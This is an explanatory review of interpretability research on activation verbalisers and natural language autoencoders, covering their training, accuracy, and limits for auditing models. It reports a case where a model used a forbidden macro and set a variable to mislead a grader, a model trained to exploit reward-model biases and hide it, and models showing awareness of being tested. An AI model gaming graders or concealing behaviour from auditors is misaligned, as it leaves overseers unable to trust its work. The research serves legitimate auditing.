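Researchers can train a probe only if they already know what to look for. An activation verbaliser is a language model that takes another model's activations as input and describes them in words. *Activation Oracles* (Karvonen, Chua and colleagues, 2025) trained verbalisers to answer questions about activations. The verbaliser's prompt contains placeholder tokens followed by a question, such as whether a text is positive. The researchers rescale a vector from the model under study to the length of the vector already at each placeholder, then add it there.

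In each of about a million training examples, the verbaliser had to answer questions about a system prompt, classify a text, or predict the words just before or after the point where the researchers had taken the activations. The researchers knew the right answers because they had the texts.

On the secret-keeping models, the verbaliser identified the secret word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that reads activations. On the coded instruction, it scored 59%, compared with 52% for the best earlier method of this kind, and both were far below the text-only methods. Karvonen and colleagues warn that the verbaliser is often wrong and gives an answer even when it has little evidence.

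Natural language autoencoders don't need questions with known answers. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, built them from two copies of the model under study. One copy, the verbaliser, turns an activation vector h into a short text. The other, the reconstructor, sees only that text and tries to recover the vector. If ĥ is its attempt, training reduces the average of

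‖h − ĥ‖²,

which is the squared distance between the two vectors. The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression, and the verbaliser by reinforcement learning, with a higher reward for a smaller distance. The researchers report the fraction of variance explained,

FVE = 1 − (average of ‖h − ĥ‖²) / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²),

where h̄ is the average activation. It reached 0.6 to 0.8 for three Claude models, so the remaining error was 20 to 40% of what they would get by always guessing the average.

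The objective rewards any text that the reconstructor can decode, whether or not people can read it. The researchers therefore first trained both copies on summaries written by Claude Opus 4.5, then penalised the verbaliser for departing from that style. Without the summaries, some early runs produced garbled text even as reconstruction improved.

### A channel that does not depend on willingness

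The verbaliser is rewarded for describing the activation well enough that it can be rebuilt from the description, not for pleasing a user or keeping a secret. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suggest that it may therefore report honestly even when the model under study would not. They also argue that a model asked a follow-up question can draw new conclusions from the whole conversation, while the verbaliser has only one activation to work from.

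Anthropic has used these descriptions of activations to check models before release. In one case, Claude Mythos Preview used a macro despite instructions not to, and set a variable called "No_macro_used" to "True". The descriptions presented the variable as a way to mislead a grader, although the model never mentioned a grader in its output.

Nobody can check that reading directly, so the researchers also tested whether descriptions change when they should. They took descriptions from 50 random points in each Claude Opus 4.6 transcript and flagged the transcript if any of them showed awareness of being tested. This flagged 4% of ordinary coding sessions. It flagged more than 5% of transcripts in 10 of 16 safety and ability tests, including seven in which the model never voiced any suspicion. More realistic wording lowered the rate or left it unchanged.

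Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, accept that something in the activations tracks the difference between tests and real use. But they point out that a state encoding artificial wording or benchmark format would change in the same way as a belief about being tested. More generally, they argue that a good reconstruction shows only that a description contains enough information to identify an activation. The description can still be wrong about what the activation does in the model.

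Some causal evidence suggests that the descriptions capture more than an identifying label. When Claude Opus 4.6 was about to complete a couplet with "rabbit", the researchers changed the rabbit-related words in the description to mouse-related ones. They converted both descriptions back into vectors and added the difference to the model's activations. In about half of the samples, the model then ended the line with "mouse" or "house". This supports interpreting that activation as a plan for the rhyme, but it doesn't validate descriptions that nobody has tested this way.

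Many individual claims are also false. Given a text about Korean history, the verbaliser named a source that the text never mentions. Claims about the general theme were more often right than claims about details, and true claims tended to recur at neighbouring positions. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) reduced false claims by adding a short final phase of training in which a judge model rewarded true claims about the text and penalised false ones. When they applied this reward throughout training, the descriptions became vague. The judge can check only claims about the text, so claims about what the model is thinking could still be wrong.

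### Whose knowledge is in the description?

A verbaliser is itself a language model that knows many facts. If it describes an activation as being about the dollar, the model under study may have retrieved the name of the currency. Or the verbaliser may have recognised that the text was about the United States and supplied the currency itself. This is the main objection of Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2026), in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*

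They re-examined an existing test with six kinds of facts, such as a country's currency or an athlete's sport. As a control, they gave a model the original text and the question but no activations. The figures are average accuracies:

| Method | Llama 3.1 8B | Ministral 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Trained verbaliser with activations | 0.64 | 0.61 |
| Untrained verbaliser with activations | 0.38 | 0.27 |
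| Same model with the text only | 0.64 | 0.68 |

A good score on this test is therefore no evidence that a verbaliser reveals anything beyond the input. To find out whether a verbaliser could recover the input, the researchers trained another model to reconstruct the text from Llama's activations, then had an ordinary copy of Llama answer from the reconstruction. This copy matched or beat the trained verbaliser on four of the six kinds of facts. It scored 0.82 against the verbaliser's 0.79 for currencies, but 0.76 against 0.84 for athletes' sports.

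In another experiment, Li and colleagues gave the verbaliser knowledge that the model under study lacked. The verbaliser tended to make up answers from its own knowledge, although the activations could not have contained them. They conclude that these methods may reveal what a model has added to its input only when both models know similar things.

*Faithful Activation Verbalization* (2026) proposes a partial remedy. One model reconstructs a text from the activation without being given the question, and a separate model then answers the question given only that text. This prevents the question from suggesting an answer to the model that reads the activation, but the second model can still answer from its own knowledge.

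A stronger reply is to test the verbaliser on facts it was never trained on. Karvonen and colleagues invented 100 people with favourite foods, sports and other attributes, and trained models on 500 texts about each person. They gave a trained model only the sentence "My name is" with one of the names, and asked a verbaliser built from the original model about that person. The open models' verbalisers were right about 14% of the time, compared with about 5% without verbaliser training, and the one for Claude Haiku 3.5 was right 35% of the time. Neither the prompt nor the verbaliser contained the facts, so the improvement probably came from the activations. The improvement is small, however, and Li and colleagues had found no significant improvement over chance in a similar earlier test.

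The same reasoning applies to the guessing-game models, since the verbaliser had never learned which word each of them was hiding. It doesn't apply to the best-known success of natural language autoencoders, in which Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested a version of Claude Haiku 3.5. Like the Llama model in the adapter tests, this model had learned to exploit invented biases in a reward model and to conceal that it did so. An auditing agent with the autoencoder could discover, without access to the training data, that the model knew about these biases. But the researchers had built the autoencoder from the same model, so the verbaliser already had the knowledge in its parameters.

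This matters less to a developer who wants to know what a model has learned, because the verbaliser's knowledge came from that model, so the developer is in effect questioning a copy that no longer keeps the secret. It matters more when the question is whether the model was using the knowledge when it wrote a particular answer. A verbaliser built from the model before it learned the secret could distinguish knowledge the model was using from knowledge the verbaliser already had. This may be practical, because *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues, 2026) reports that an autoencoder can be reused on lightly fine-tuned versions of its model without retraining. Reconstruction became noticeably worse only for the largest of the four models tested.

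Bazzani and Mossing looked for knowledge that a model has but cannot state. They asked Qwen3-8B to judge a blogger's age group, the period of a book, or an essay writer's native language. For almost all of 32 wordings of the question, Qwen was more accurate when it read descriptions of 4 to 8 of its activations than when it read the text itself. The descriptions therefore contained information that Qwen did not report when asked. But Claude Opus 4.8 did much better from the text alone, so a capable outside model could get the information without seeing Qwen's activations. Some of the gain may also come from training the verbaliser, which wrote the descriptions, to make them informative. To test this, researchers could train a copy of Qwen to describe the text in the same style and see whether those descriptions help as much.

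### Naming an influence without its effect

An auditor often wants to know why a model did something as well as what it was representing. In August 2026, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues tested this in *Would this change your answer?*, using unexpected behaviour that nobody had planted. For example, Gemma 3 27B misstated the range of a random-number function in 26 of 30 replies. When the researchers renamed the function's parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the error appeared in only one of 30 replies.

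Claude Opus 4.8 then had to predict whether such edits would change a model's behaviour. It always saw the conversation, and in some conditions it could also use an activation oracle, a natural language autoencoder or a sparse autoencoder. None of these tools improved its predictions for either model tested. The result was the same when GPT-5.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro made the predictions.

The autoencoder's descriptions usually mentioned both the relevant feature of the prompt and the behaviour, but they said the feature caused the behaviour for only 0.6% of the edits that changed it. Karvonen and colleagues also gave Claude Opus a description of the behaviour in each of four published case studies of autoencoders, and it could guess the cause every time without seeing any activations.

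Sood's *Natural Language Autoencoders can verbalize influence but don't report whether it changed* measured the same gap with two small autoencoders, one for Qwen and one for Gemma. Each model answered opinion questions with and without pressure towards one option, such as a claim that most people had chosen it. A simple classifier trained on the words in the autoencoders' descriptions predicted the direction of the pressure with an AUROC of at least 0.81 and the model's answer with at least 0.98. It did little better than chance at predicting whether the pressure had changed the answer, with an AUROC of 0.58 to 0.60.

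Scores for that last question were much higher on a second dataset (0.83 to 0.92), but that dataset contained only 32 distinct claims, so similar wording may have helped the classifier. Sood also tried a judge model, which missed an artificial word planted in every description of a changed answer. A judge's failure to find an influence is therefore poor evidence that the description doesn't mention it.

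Sood found that a linear probe on the activations did better than the verbaliser's descriptions of them, reaching 0.77 on one dataset where the descriptions reached 0.58. Adding a true sentence about whether the pressure had worked helped the reconstructor no more than adding a false one. Sood concludes that the activations contain this information but that training does not reward the verbaliser for reporting it.

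Bazzani and Mossing consider it possible that the activations contain little information about whether an influence changed an answer. That depends on what the model would have done without the influence, which the model never computes. In their test of misleading hints, scores stopped improving early in training, and changes that helped on most other tests made no difference. The probe doesn't settle the matter because there was no comparison with another model's activations, so it may only have detected questions on which models are easily swayed.

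### How planted secrets differ from ordinary knowledge

Activation-reading tools have done well on planted secrets but added nothing in the August experiment. Karvonen and colleagues suggest this is because a planted secret shows up as a concept that is out of place, such as gold in a conversation that never mentions it, so an auditor can look for concepts absent from the prompt. The cause of ordinary behaviour is usually in the prompt, so it doesn't stand out this way. A tool's success at finding secret words may therefore be weak evidence that it can explain a natural mistake.

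How a secret is trained into a model can also affect how well each method uncovers it. In the secret-word experiment, adding ordinary chat to the training data changed the ranking of the methods. Cywiński and colleagues also note that each of their secrets came from a single round of fine-tuning. A model that learned a secret over months of varied training might store it in a more distributed way, making it harder to read from the activations.

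Planted facts may also be held less firmly than real ones. The models that had learned about 100 invented people answered more than 80% of open questions about them correctly, but were close to chance on yes-or-no versions of the same questions. Real facts tend to show the opposite pattern, and the models that Calderon and colleagues tested could often recognise an answer they failed to produce. Many of the planted facts would not count as known under Calderon and colleagues' definition of knowing a fact. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that such facts may not be robustly encoded in the activations, which could be one reason their verbaliser recovered so few.
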